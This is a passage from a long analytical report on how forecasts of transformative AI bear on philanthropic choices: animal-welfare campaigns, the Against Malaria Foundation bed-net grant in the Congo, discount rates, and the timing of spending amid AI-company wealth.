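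The argument from catastrophe would also apply to nuclear war, and few people think the threat of nuclear war makes all other work useless. Rethink Priorities accepts that AI may be far more dangerous, citing Ord's estimates of a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI over a century and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons. But at 1 in 10, a project whose benefits all come after the danger still keeps 90% of its expected value. Even a 50% chance of catastrophe would only halve it, and a factor of two is small compared with the usual uncertainty about which cause is better. Some catastrophes would also leave animals alive in worse conditions, which makes protecting them more important.

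A field that stops working while it waits loses its experts, and some of what it learns by continuing will stay useful, such as whether chickens are sentient and what makes them suffer. Rethink Priorities also suggested that if AI might equally help or hinder a plan, the two possibilities could cancel out and leave the plan as good as before. Even apart from worries about cluelessness, this is hard to accept for a cage-free pledge. The pledge loses all its value if egg farming ends, and it is difficult to think of an equally likely change that would double it.

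The assumption behind all three arguments is also doubtful, because the transition may consist of many changes spread over decades, which would leave time for other work to have an effect. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end in human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy still mattered after the atomic bomb. One failed prediction is weak evidence about AI, but it is a reason not to plan for only two or three extreme outcomes.

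Work on other causes may also improve the transition to transformative AI. If AI systems learn their values partly from what people write and do, research on what animals feel and campaigns that change public attitudes could affect how those systems treat animals. If this counts as AI work, the argument for prioritizing AI no longer requires moving money away from animal groups.

### A test for what AI will solve

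Rethink Priorities proposed judging projects one at a time, and offered a tentative set of questions:

- How many separate obstacles does success involve? They may be technical, cultural, legal or economic.
- Is AI likely to be good at overcoming them? The researchers were most confident about technical obstacles, followed by economic ones.
- Will opponents use AI too?
- When will the project's benefits arrive?

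The number of obstacles matters because a good invention can still fail at a later step. There are excellent treatments for HIV, for example, but political changes in the United States have removed much of the money and organisation that got them to patients.

AI is less likely to undercut a project that helps animals within a year or two than one that takes fifteen years. But a slow campaign to change people's values could become more important if AI multiplies the effects of whatever values they hold when it arrives.

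### Would AI end factory farming?

Bollard runs Coefficient Giving's farm animal welfare programme. *Not inevitable, not impossible* (Bollard, 2025) rejected both the belief that factory farming is certain to end and the belief that it can never end. Either belief gives people a reason not to work on ending it. Some of those who think it is certain to end are technological optimists.

Their best argument rests on cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells without raising an animal. AI might find a way to make it for a fraction of the price of ordinary meat. Rethink Priorities thought that even then, building the factories would probably take years. One commenter on the essay replied that it might take only a couple of years, because AI could go straight to an efficient process, investors would have far more money, and companies could build many factories at once. Clatterbuck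 agreed that building capacity was not a significant bottleneck. She was more worried that social and legal barriers would stop people from switching and so discourage investment in the factories.

Hannah McKay of Rethink Priorities argued similarly during the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026) that cultivated meat has to get past regulators, politicians and consumers in turn, so it is unlikely to get past all of them.

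Suppose there is a 95% chance that AI invents a cheap process, an 80% chance that companies then build enough plants, a 50% chance that governments allow sales and a 40% chance that most people switch. The chance of all four is

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 15%

But a very low price could weaken the later barriers, since shoppers would have more reason to switch and governments would face more pressure to allow sales. If the last two chances rise to 70% and 80%, the combined chance is 43%. These figures are invented, and the disagreement is largely about how much a low price would weaken these barriers. Clatterbuck thought that meat far cheaper than conventional meat might change habits quickly, but was very unsure.

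Greater wealth might also help by letting people pay for meat and eggs from animals kept in much better conditions, or subsidise these products for others. Clatterbuck found this more plausible than a general switch to cultivated meat, because many well-off customers already pay extra for higher welfare. But rich countries have industrialised their farms even as they became more concerned about animals, so wealth alone can't be relied on to improve conditions.

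Unlike malaria, factory farming has an industry working to preserve it, and that industry will also have AI. Precision livestock farming uses sensors, cameras and software to monitor animals, which might catch illness early or help a farm keep more animals at a profit. AI could also remove the practical problems that have limited fish and insect farming.

*AI can help animal advocacy more than it can help industrial farming* argues the opposite. Advocacy depends on information, and AI can search farm footage for signs of abuse or check supply records against a company's promises. But the advantage from footage depends on getting access to it. Advocates need a leak, a law or the owner's permission, while a farm can use its own cameras to raise output from the day it installs them.

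The remaining question is whose values AI would follow. An AI that did what most people want today might treat factory farming as acceptable and make it cheaper. If today's attitudes then became permanent, the usual slow growth of concern for animals might stop.

The debate week's motion was "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". Comments leaned towards disagreement, according to a summary by the AI model Claude that Toby Tremlett posted in *AGI & Animals Symposium* (2026). The most common reason was that economic and technological progress has so far been bad for animals. Supporters mostly replied that abundance would make alternatives cheaper than animal farming. Simon Eckerström Liedholm of Wild Animal Initiative put the chance of a good outcome for animals at about 30% if AGI went well for people. Aidan Kankyoku, who writes about animal advocacy, put it at about 70%,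 but thought that too low to justify neglecting animals in work on AI's values. Both figures cover wild animals too, so neither is an estimate of the chance that factory farming ends.

In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob of Forethought and Ben West are more confident about farming itself. They expect some new technology to replace farmed animals eventually, as tractors replaced oxen. They think people who keep animals in a transformed world will probably do so out of attachment to nature, which would make wild animals the larger concern. This is a good reason not to assume factory farming will last for centuries, but it doesn't help hens caged before such a technology arrives.

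### Undercut or outweighed?

The main objection to Rethink Priorities' essay is that it answers the wrong argument. One commenter accepted that AI leaves much other work about as valuable as before, but thought AI was so important that work on it would almost always do more good. Showing that a hen campaign still works doesn't establish that it does as much good as work on AI.

Another commenter proposed a milder version of undercutting, in which AI removes 50–90% of a project's expected value rather than all of it. For example, an animal project worth 10 units without AI would be worth 3 if it lost 70% of its value.

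| AI project's value | Against the animal project at 10 | Against the animal project at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Animal project wins | Animal project wins |
| 5 | Animal project wins | AI project wins |
| 20 | AI project wins | AI project wins |

Whether AI undercuts work on farmed animals changes the choice only when the AI project is worth between 3 and 10. An AI project worth 20 is the better choice either way, so a donor who accepts that figure can ignore the debate about cultivated meat.

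Duffy's estimates show how this might work with less arbitrary numbers. With Rethink Priorities' welfare range for hens, a cage-free campaign yields an estimated 1,132 healthy years per $1,000, compared with 188 for a project that cuts extinction risk by 1.6 basis points per $1 billion. If these estimates leave out AI's effect on farming, AI would have to remove more than 83% of the campaign's value before the extinction project did better. If the project cut risk by 7.2 basis points instead, a loss of just over 25% would be enough. With the low welfare range for hens, both extinction projects beat the campaign even if AI removes none of its value. A donor therefore needs a view on how much hens matter before AI's effect on egg farming can decide the choice between them.

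AI projects can lose value too. If the AI project worth 20 depends on regulations that will take ten years to pass, and there is a 90% chance that AI will have made them irrelevant by then, its expected value falls to 2, less than the animal project's 3. So a fair comparison has to apply the same scepticism to both.

Clatterbuck doubted that AI work outweighs everything else. She thought some large projects on factory farming or climate change might have huge effects in areas where AI wouldn't be much help. AI could also make a project more valuable. For instance, if farms were likely to use a particular AI technology to confine animals more cheaply, a campaign to ban that technology would look much more valuable.

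The commenter doubted that this happens often, and thought a project that looked great without AI would rarely look much better once AI was taken into account. Clatterbuck's example fits that view fairly well, since AI would be the reason for choosing to work on a ban on a new farming technology. The example supports changing what animal groups do more than continuing as before. Another commenter worried that people would make only small adjustments to their existing work instead of asking whether they could do far more good elsewhere.

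A reader told Conrad, the grantmaker for alternatives to animal protein, that it was strange to come to expect AI so soon and not consider moving to a job that would help it go well. Conrad agreed and was considering a move, but thought that most animal grantmakers would stay because they know their own field and an AI funder could hire someone with years of relevant experience. That is a reasonable defence for a specialist. In the example above, an expert on animals whose AI work would be worth 2 instead of 20 should keep working on animals. The defence doesn't apply to their donors, who can redirect their money without retraining. Conrad also admitted that it might partly be a form of denial.

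### Quick gains and lasting ones

Anima International, an animal charity, asked for advice on how TAI should change animal advocacy, and Vaintrob and West spent about three days on the answer. Both mostly think about AI and neither was working on animal welfare, so they held their views lightly. Their recommendations cover three kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Examples | Their view |
|---|---|---|
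| Quick gains before TAI | AI tools for enforcing companies' promises; training advocates to use AI | Promising, if the benefits arrive soon |
| Efforts meant to last through TAI | Preventing laws that would keep farming going artificially | Worth researching, but not ready for large grants |
| Work on how AI systems treat animals | Changing the written principles or tests that companies use in training | Good for people who are well placed to do it, but not a reason to move money from promising projects |

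For quick gains, they suggested a crude rule, which was to ignore any benefit more than ten years away. A less strict rule is to assume a 10% chance each year that events make a reform irrelevant. The chance that it still matters in year *t* is then 0.9 to the power *t*. A reform that starts helping animals in the first year would be useful for an expected 9 years, compared with 3.5 years for one that starts in the tenth. A nine-year delay therefore reduces the expected value by about 60%.

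Accounting for AI can change estimates a lot. An evaluation of Anima International's work in Poland assumed that companies' promises would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Vaintrob and West sketched an alternative that allowed for AI, with a median of 9 years.

Ignoring benefits that would come after transformative AI also changes which charities look best. Vasco Grilo, a commenter who recommends charities for invertebrates, calculated the effect on the Shrimp Welfare Project, which supplies equipment for stunning shrimp before slaughter. He assumed that a stunner would start working about 1.6 years after a donation and help for ten years. Counting only the first ten years after the donation leaves 84% of the benefit, and counting only the first five leaves 34%. The other invertebrate groups he recommended do research, which takes longer to help animals, and he would stop recommending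 them under either limit. Grilo expected AI to take longer, however, and preferred to count later benefits.

Cage-free campaigners persuaded companies to make promises due almost a decade later, then used those promises to justify state laws that forced the companies to comply. *Input needed AI animal advocacy*, a post on the blog Sandcastles, praises this patience but concludes that the strategy is no longer viable in 2026.

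In a comment on Vaintrob and West's review, Bollard said he thought they were too quick to dismiss what happens after TAI. He listed six ways the world might look by 2050, using McDonald's cage-free promise as his example. The promise would be irrelevant if no physical humans were left, if people ate completely different food, or if they no longer wanted McDonald's. It would still matter if McDonald's survived a radical change, if AGI turned out to be more like the internet, or if AGI never arrived. He saw no obvious reason to think the first three were more likely than the others.

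West replied that companies had felt justified in dropping their promises when egg prices rose by about 40%, so replacing all their workers with machines would give them an even better excuse. He also expected that, with that much automation, companies would find something more profitable than cages, though it might be crueller. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, gave the first two of Bollard's outcomes a combined chance of about 80%, including a 50% chance that everyone dies. Michael St Jules thought tastes would change more slowly, because most people alive after TAI would have grown up with today's food.

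Suppose a promise would help hens for 37 years without AI, and TAI arrives after ten. If the promise has no chance of surviving TAI, it helps for 10 years. With a 15% chance of surviving, the expected total is about 14 years, and with a 50% chance it is 23.5. Counting the later benefits as zero is therefore fairly harmless for someone as pessimistic as Dickens, but it omits more than half the expected value for someone who finds Bollard's six outcomes about equally likely.

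People who want their work to last through TAI need a specific reason to expect that it will. Vaintrob and West gave the example of an American rule that has the government buy surplus farm products. If AI enforced such a rule, farming animals could stay profitable even if nobody wanted the meat. They most wanted people to research how to prevent this kind of lock-in, but they hadn't found any concrete opportunities.

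Laws that seem to protect animals can also harm them if they last too long. A declaration of the "rights of Mother Earth" would protect every being from certain kinds of genetic modification. West worried that locking in such a right could prevent people from altering farmed animals so that they feel less pain.

Work on AI's values has similar problems. Today's training methods may not carry over to later systems, and competition may shape what those systems do more than their values do, just as it now makes cruelty-free farms hard to run. An AI with a fixed idea of good treatment for hens might keep hen farms going after people no longer needed them. Dickens replied that an AI that could misunderstand its goals that badly would almost certainly wipe out humanity anyway. Vaintrob and West still thought animal-friendly values were probably good, and preferred general principles to detailed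 rules about particular species.

They rejected the argument that the number of animals at stake justifies pursuing even a tiny chance of influence, because a speculative project may be just as likely to do harm as good. Others are more willing to try indirect routes. *A list of feasible transformative AI x animals interventions* includes improving the reputation of animal welfare among people in technology, in the hope that AI will pick up the values of the people around it, and campaigning for a pause in AI development.

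### What funders and groups changed

Some animal groups had begun to adapt by mid-2025. AI for Animals, which builds a community around these questions, announced in July that it was becoming Sentient Futures, partly to avoid committing itself to one theory of how to help. It also planned a wargame to explore how different projects might turn out for animals once AGI arrived. The same month, *How could AI affect different animal advocacy interventions?* (Xia and Taylor, 2025) examined ways AI might worsen or reduce animal suffering. Animal Charity Evaluators asked five groups that it recommends or funds how they were using AI and preparing for it, and published their answers in *The impacts of AI on animal advocacy*.

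In 2026 The Navigation Fund, Coefficient Giving and Stray Dog Institute contributed to a pooled fund for work on AI and animals. *Request for Proposals for AI x Animals*, which invited applications until 30 April, estimated that the fund could usefully spend around $500,000. It favoured projects that would teach advocates to use AI, build the field, or do practical research on subjects such as new forms of animal exploitation. The organisers described the fund as an experiment and said they were still learning. This approach is close to what Vaintrob and West had advised, and a small fund suits a field with few proven projects.

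Ordinary animal grantmaking seems to have changed less. In August 2026 Conrad thought that funders were doing best at preparing for a large increase in donations, with some raising their spending early and looking for projects that could grow quickly. Conrad thought they had done much less to work out which grants would still make sense if TAI arrived within a few years.

Conrad's suggestion for alternative proteins follows the logic of Rethink Priorities' test. If AI will speed up research on cultivated meat, money for that research matters less and money for legal and regulatory work matters more, because a cheap product is no use where governments ban it. This is a sensible bet if AI speeds up science but leaves governments and markets recognisable. If AI transforms those too, today's food laws may not matter much, and a grant that gets hens out of cages next year is the safer choice.

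## Global health grants made in expectation of transformative AI

Coefficient Giving has tried both approaches in global health. In summer 2026 it invited proposals for preparing health systems and economies for transformative AI, mainly in poorer countries. That same summer it announced its largest grant ever, for bed nets that will wear out within about five years. The funding for the nets is at least nine times the funding for the proposals.

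### The call for proposals

In Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, the funder offered $10–30 million in total. It admitted that the vast majority of its work on health, science and economic growth wasn't focused on the possibility of TAI. The call leaves extinction and other catastrophes to a separate fund and covers futures that break sharply with the past without ending in disaster. Coefficient Giving sketched four, which could overlap:

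| Scenario | What would then hold people back | Example of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Decades of medical progress in a few years | Approving new treatments and getting them to the poor | Rules on patents and access for drugs that AI discovers |
| AI speeds up drug design much more than trials, regulation or manufacturing | The slower stages | Clinical trial sites in poorer countries |
| Explosive economic growth | Ways to distribute money, and political support for more aid | Plans for raising aid as the gains arrive |
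| AI closes off a usual route out of poverty | Lost jobs and less tax revenue from wages | Tax systems that depend less on wages |

Many countries have grown richer by moving from farming into factory work and then into services. In the last scenario, automation brings factories back to rich countries and AI takes over call centres and outsourced programming, so a poor country may have no industry to move into. Its large young population, usually an economic advantage, could become a burden.

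Coefficient Giving gave examples of projects at three grant sizes. For less than $100,000, someone might map which jobs in poorer countries AI threatens, or study how TAI should change cost-effectiveness estimates. A grant of up to $1 million could pay for a quarterly survey of incomes and hours in outsourcing, or for a policy expert to work inside a government. Larger grants could start new organisations, such as one that uses mobile-money or satellite data to make trials of aid programmes faster and cheaper. The call excludes projects that only use AI as a tool in clinics, schools or farms, which Coefficient Giving supports through its ordinary grants.

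The funder planned to consider importance, neglectedness and tractability when choosing between applications. It wanted new organisations and people new to the subject, and was very unlikely to fund research without a clear path to impact, such as a particular official's decision it would inform. Mousa, a programme officer at the funder, told applicants they didn't need to quantify their impact. Applications closed on 21 August, and Coefficient Giving's page for the call lists no awards.

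The call could easily be worth its cost, which is at most $30 million, or 3% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has committed to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. If the research made a later budget of that size just over 3% more effective, it would do more good than adding the $30 million to the budget. But some of the suggested studies take 12 to 18 months, so one that starts in early 2027 might not produce results until the middle of 2028. That would be too late to help if the most aggressive forecasts of AI progress are right.

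### The largest bed-net grant

GiveWell approved the bed-net grant in May 2026, and the two organisations announced it in August. It gives the Against Malaria Foundation $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, of which Coefficient Giving provides $212 million and GiveWell the rest. (Coefficient Giving will also donate any equity it gets from investing in AI and biosecurity companies to the foundation, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).)

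The grant will buy about 92 million nets for distribution between 2027 and 2029. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that the grant will avert 67,000 deaths, or about $4,100 per death averted. Only about half the nets are additional, because the Global Fund, a large international funder of malaria programmes, would otherwise have bought some itself. It will now spend that money on delivery.

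GiveWell says roughly 16 of the country's 26 provinces would have had no campaign, while Coefficient Giving (2026) says 10. GiveWell's number comes from an assessment by the Against Malaria Foundation, which has an interest in the answer. If the lower number is right, the grant may avert fewer deaths than GiveWell expects.

The evidence that nets work is much stronger than the evidence for the projects in the call. Congolese provinces hold their net campaigns at different times, so GiveWell compared nearby households on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had recently received nets. It found fewer malaria infections and child deaths where the nets were newer. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that an independent researcher has tried to replicate this result and that GiveWell is still reviewing the attempt.

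The same research found that more than 80% of children under one sleep under a net just after a campaign, but about 50% do two years later and about 20% after three years. GiveWell estimates that a net in the Congo stays useful for about 18 months, so the grant also pays for an earlier second campaign in up to five provinces where malaria is worst.

### Why payoff time matters

Short-lived benefits are a weakness in a stable world, but they are less of a drawback if the world may soon change completely. Assume again, as for the animal reforms, a 10% chance each year that the benefits stop mattering, and count the first year in full. If a programme would have produced equal benefits for *n* years, the share of its value that remains is

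(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) ÷ *n* = (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1*n*

The table adds a lower and a higher chance for comparison.

| Years of equal benefits | 4% chance a year | 10% chance a year | 20% chance a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 92% | 82% | 67% |
| 10 | 84% | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 70% | 44% | 25% |
| 40 | 50% | 25% | 12% |

At a discount rate of 10% a year, a programme with forty years of benefits has to look almost four times as good before discounting to match one with two years of benefits. A delay before the benefits start reduces their value further. Deworming charities, for example, give children drugs against parasitic worms, largely in the hope that they will earn more as adults. If forty years of higher earnings begin ten years after the treatment, discounting leaves about 9% of their value.

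For the Congo grant, the wait for the nets matters more than their short life. GiveWell approved the money in 2026, and the average net will reach a household about two years later, which reduces its expected value to 81% of what it would otherwise be. Accounting for the protection being spread over 18 months lowers the figure only slightly more, to 78%. GiveWell rated the grant at about 16 times its benchmark, a fixed amount of good per dollar, when its minimum for funding was 6 times. After the adjustment, the grant would score about 12.5. The yearly chance would have to reach about 35% for the grant to fall to the minimum, assuming GiveWell didn't adjust the minimum too.

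Adjusting for transformative AI is harder for GiveWell's newer work on health systems, which includes supply chains and data. In GiveWell's *Growing Needs, Shrinking Aid*, its researcher Meika Ball says these programmes could plausibly be very cost-effective if they last. A benefit spread evenly over ten years keeps 65% of its expected value if transformative AI has a 10% chance of ending it each year. But a country that can move medicines reliably is also better placed to use whatever drugs AI discovers, so it might be right to adjust the value of some of these programmes upwards.

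### GiveWell's allowance for AI

In 2022 GiveWell discounted future benefits by 4% a year. It attributed 1.4 percentage points of this to "temporal uncertainty", the yearly chance that a catastrophe, political instability or a major economic change would prevent the expected benefits. This allowance could cover AI, but GiveWell gave no separate figure for it.

*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argues that 1.4 points was too low. Ajeya Cotra had recently put a 50% chance on TAI by 2040, then 18 years away. If the yearly chance *x* is constant, (1 − *x*)¹⁸ = 0.5, which makes *x* about 3.8%. To allow for other upheavals as well, the post suggests a total discount rate of 7%, which would cut the estimated value of deworming charities by about 45%.

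Others recommended smaller changes. Sanjay Joshi of SoGive, a group that analyses charities, put the catastrophe component at 2.3 percentage points and the whole discount rate at 4.8%, which would cut deworming's value by about 15%. Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* tentatively recommended keeping the temporal-uncertainty component.

Forecasters now expect TAI much sooner than they did then. Toby Ord's one-in-five chance of TAI within five years is equivalent to about 4.4% a year. Ryan Greenblatt's 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years is equivalent to 13% a year, though automating AI research wouldn't by itself make a bed net useless. On either forecast, 1.4 points looks too low for a programme whose benefits TAI would end.

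GiveWell doesn't appear to make a separate adjustment for AI in its case for the Congo grant. Its main listed concerns are that other funders may pull back, that the Against Malaria Foundation has little experience of running distributions itself, and that the extra campaigns may overload the national malaria programme. GiveWell also didn't mention AI when it answered donors' questions about an uncertain future after a webinar in December 2025. Its answers were mostly about cuts to foreign aid. Putting aid cuts ahead of AI is reasonable for nets, since the American aid freeze had already left several countries short of malaria tests and medicines, but it is much harder to defend for deworming.

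### Why a saved life is different

In the payoff calculation, a benefit either continues unchanged or becomes worthless. This fits a bed net, which is useless once malaria is gone. It also fits extra income fairly well, because a few more dollars a month matter less to someone whom AI has made rich. It fits a child's survival less well, because a child who survives malaria will live through whatever comes next, and the value of having survived may change with it.

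Suppose the child would live another 60 years in a world without TAI, and TAI arrives in ten years. There are three ways it might go:

- AI kills everyone. The child has gained 10 years.
- AI goes well, but her country gets none of the gains. She lives the 60 years she would have had anyway.
- AI goes well and the gains reach her. After the first 10 years she lives another 80, each 25% better, which makes 10 + 80 × 1.25 = 110.

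If the chances are 30%, 35% and 35%, her expected gain is 0.3 × 10 + 0.35 × 60 + 0.35 × 110, or 62.5 years. That is slightly more than the 60 years she would gain in a world without AI, despite a 30% chance of extinction. Applying the 10% yearly discount to those 60 years would leave about 10. The inputs are invented, but the example shows that the discount can be badly wrong for saved lives even when it is about right for earnings.

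A commenter on the 2022 post made much the same point and suggested discounting life-saving programmes only for the chance of extinction or global catastrophe. The commenter thought TAI was unlikely to have saved the child anyway, because GiveWell's programmes deliver their benefits within a few years. To make the Congo grant unnecessary, AI would have to produce a better defence against malaria and get it to Congolese villages by about 2030.

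Joshi thought GiveWell applied the catastrophe discount inconsistently across outcomes. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluators of Rethink Priorities' review disagreed about the wider question of discounting health benefits.

There is also a danger in the other direction, because life-extension technology could give some people far longer lives, as a commenter pointed out. A 1% chance that the child lives for 10,000 years adds 100 years to her expected gain, more than everything else combined. A donor who includes that chance is again basing the grant on a tiny probability that can't be measured.

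### Would the gains reach poor countries?

The child's expected gain would be 80 years if good AI outcomes always reached her country and 45 if they never did. The projects in Coefficient Giving's call are meant to make those outcomes more likely to reach it, and any success would benefit her neighbours as much as her. The grant and the call support each other to some extent, because a saved life is worth more if the survivor shares in the gains from AI.

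Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* argues that AI's effect on a poor country depends on what is holding the country back as well as on what AI can do. In the Congo, bed-net campaigns face several obstacles that better science wouldn't remove. The Global Fund gives no country more than 10% of its malaria money. Past campaigns ran late because the government couldn't fund a full round in advance. GiveWell expects fighting to cancel one or two of the coming campaigns, and estimates that 8% of nets go missing before delivery.

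A new malaria drug would run into many of the same problems. A vaccine that lasted for life would avoid some of them, since health workers would have to reach each child only once. AI progress could therefore help a great deal even if governments and roads didn't improve, but only if it produced inventions that were easier to deliver.

Explosive growth could pay for all of this if rich countries chose to share the proceeds. The 2025 aid cuts are a bad sign, because the United States reduced its support when it was already very rich. Officials in one Zambian province told GiveWell they had lost funding for around half their staff.

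AI might also hold poor countries back by destroying the jobs they had counted on. People would then stay poor for longer than forecasters expect, so extra money in later years would be worth more to them, and the future benefits of deworming might deserve a smaller discount. The case for better tax systems would also be stronger, although they would be useful even without TAI.

### Known benefits first, or AI risk?

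Cook (2022), in *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?*, thought that effective altruists working on causes other than AI mostly ignored AGI timelines. In the same discussion, an employee of the Against Malaria Foundation, speaking personally, accepted that AGI would affect net distributions once it came, but thought the right thing to do until then was to help as many people as possible.

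*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) gives a related argument. If TAI arrives safely, it could make the world so much richer that poor people need less help from donors, which is a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner. Coefficient Giving calls this a secondary reason, after its expectation that other donors will give more in future. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, and Otis Reid, who runs its health and wellbeing work, have different TAI timelines.

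This argument is about when to spend a health budget whose size is already set. Someone worried about AI can reply that the $276 million should have gone to preventing extinction. With 8 billion people alive, spending that money on AI work would save as many lives in expectation as the grant if it cut the chance of extinction by about 8 in a million, or 0.3 basis points per $1 billion. Researchers' estimates for an effective project run from 0.1 to 10 basis points, so across most of that range AI work would save more lives in expectation, even if future generations aren't counted. The longer lives that TAI might bring don't make nets the better choice, because people saved from extinction would enjoy them too.

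This objection to the grant is serious, but the estimates are for effective projects, and the funder would have to find another $276 million worth of them. Staff time is already the main constraint on its AI work, whereas the bed-net grant needs little staff time because GiveWell does the research. If the next AI project would cut risk by only 0.1 basis points per $1 billion, the nets would save three times as many lives.

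Worldview diversification gives the funder another reason to reserve money for global health, but a donor who rejects it can still defend spending on bed nets on these grounds. The defence fails if good AI projects are going unfunded for lack of money.

Some projects might avoid the choice between helping people now and preparing for transformative AI. A contributor to the discussion of *Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines* suggested that some efforts to prevent AI catastrophes, such as easing international tensions or strengthening democracy, could also do good in the present. The same is true of a few projects in Coefficient Giving's call, since poor countries could use faster trials and sounder tax systems whatever happens with AI. However, the benefits are harder to measure than those of bed nets, and a new organisation may need years to produce any.

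Both of the funder's decisions are reasonable if TAI is likely enough to justify some preparation and the nets will probably reach people before TAI changes their lives. The same beliefs make it harder to justify slow programmes that depend on the next forty years resembling the last forty. A funder that takes its forecast seriously should consider cutting those programmes first.

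## Spend now or later: AI wealth and the timing of grants

A funder that expects TAI soon also has to decide how fast to spend its money. There may soon be much more money to spend, because founders and employees of AI companies have pledged to give away a large part of their new wealth. In September 2026, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving said their giving could add "$40-ish billion" a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public (Smith, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, 2026).

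Berger was restating someone else's estimate. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, had multiplied $370 billion of expected charitable assets by a spending rate of 10% a year, which gives $37 billion. She expected about $90 billion of the assets to come from Anthropic's founders and $60 billion from its employees. The remaining $220 billion is roughly what the OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth that spring. She chose 10% because foundations pay out 5–9% a year on average and donor-advised funds 20–25%. (A donor-advised fund is an account that gives its owner a tax deduction at once and sets no deadline for passing the money on to charities.)

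Both inputs could be far off. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich said that in earlier booms even wealthy people gave only about 1–1.5% a year. On $370 billion, that would be around $5 billion. But Reich's rate seems to be a share of people's total wealth, while Ransohoff counted only money meant for charity. In the same discussion, Berger thought 10% was reasonable but warned that everything depended on the value of two volatile companies.

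### What the donors have promised

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI had planned to go public in 2026 but now aims for the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026).

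The charitable money connected with Anthropic comes in four parts. The figures are from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), which draws on estimates by TechCrunch and the Associated Press.

| Source | Value | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Anthropic has transferred the shares to a company it owns, with no timetable for giving |
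| Employees' pledged shares | $23 billion at about $95 a share | Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $53 billion at about $95 a share | Depends on the employees' gifts |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | "Voluntary, revocable" and not legally binding |

These add up to roughly $260 billion at the 23 November share price. Donors would give away $26 billion a year if they spent at a rate of 10%, but no one has promised to do that. The Public Benefit Fund doesn't have to give anything away, and a law professor quoted in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) said Anthropic could take the money back. The share price is also unstable. It opened at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 two trading days later.

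A funder planning for 2027 should therefore treat the $40 billion as one scenario among several. Even a quarter of it would be about five times what Coefficient Giving expects to give away this year.

### The 11% rule

Suppose a dollar does one unit of good if a funder spends it today. If the funder invests it for a year instead, it grows by a fraction *g*. But suppose there is a 10% chance that TAI arrives during the year and makes the money useless, either because everyone is dead or because nobody needs help any more. The expected good from waiting is

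0.9 × (1 + *g*)

This is greater than 1 only if *g* is more than 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 11%. For any yearly chance *p*, the money has to grow by more than *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

| Yearly chance that money loses its use | Growth needed to justify waiting one year | Growth needed to justify waiting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.2% | 1.5× |
| 10% | 11.1% | 2.9× |
| 20% | 25% | 9.3× |

If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, waiting is better as long as the yearly chance that grants stop being useful is below about 4.8%. Toby Ord's forecast implies a 4.4% yearly chance of TAI, so a funder who shares it could narrowly justify waiting. Ryan Greenblatt's forecast implies a 13% yearly chance of fully automated AI research, and investments would have to grow 15% a year to justify waiting. If Greenblatt is right, a funder who thinks automated AI research would end the useful period for safety grants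 should therefore spend now.

### Diminishing returns and other donors

Taken literally, the rule means a funder should spend either everything today or nothing, because it ignores diminishing returns.

If returns to spending are logarithmic and the good done in one year doesn't depend on spending in earlier years, the best plan is to spend a fixed share of the remaining fund each year, equal to the yearly chance that money loses its use. A funder with Ord's forecast would spend 4.4% a year and one with Greenblatt's would spend 13%. The investment return doesn't affect this share. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also means the funder can save less and still have as much later, and with logarithmic returns to spending the two effects cancel out.

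This plan doesn't account for what other donors will do. On 30 November 2026, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, committed another $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, bringing their total for 2026–2028 to $4.5 billion. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that the two funders expect much more money for global health in the coming years, so it makes sense to spend now, while saving a life still costs less.

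Suppose all donors together spend $1 billion on a cause this year and will spend $4 billion a year in three years' time. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar does four times as much good now as it will then. Money held back would have to quadruple in three years, growing by about 59% a year, to do as much good. This is a much stronger reason to give early than a 10% chance of TAI, and it applies even if TAI never comes. But it depends on the new donors giving what they have promised. If total spending stays at $1 billion, the early funder gains nothing by giving sooner.

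### Work that has to come first

Reid's other reason is that charities need time to hire staff and expand before they can use much larger sums. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households through their mobile phones, offers phones for about $15 to people who don't have one. It raised investment this year to build a supply chain for many more phones, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If the expected donations arrive in 2027, the money GiveDirectly spent in 2026 will allow it to pass them on faster.

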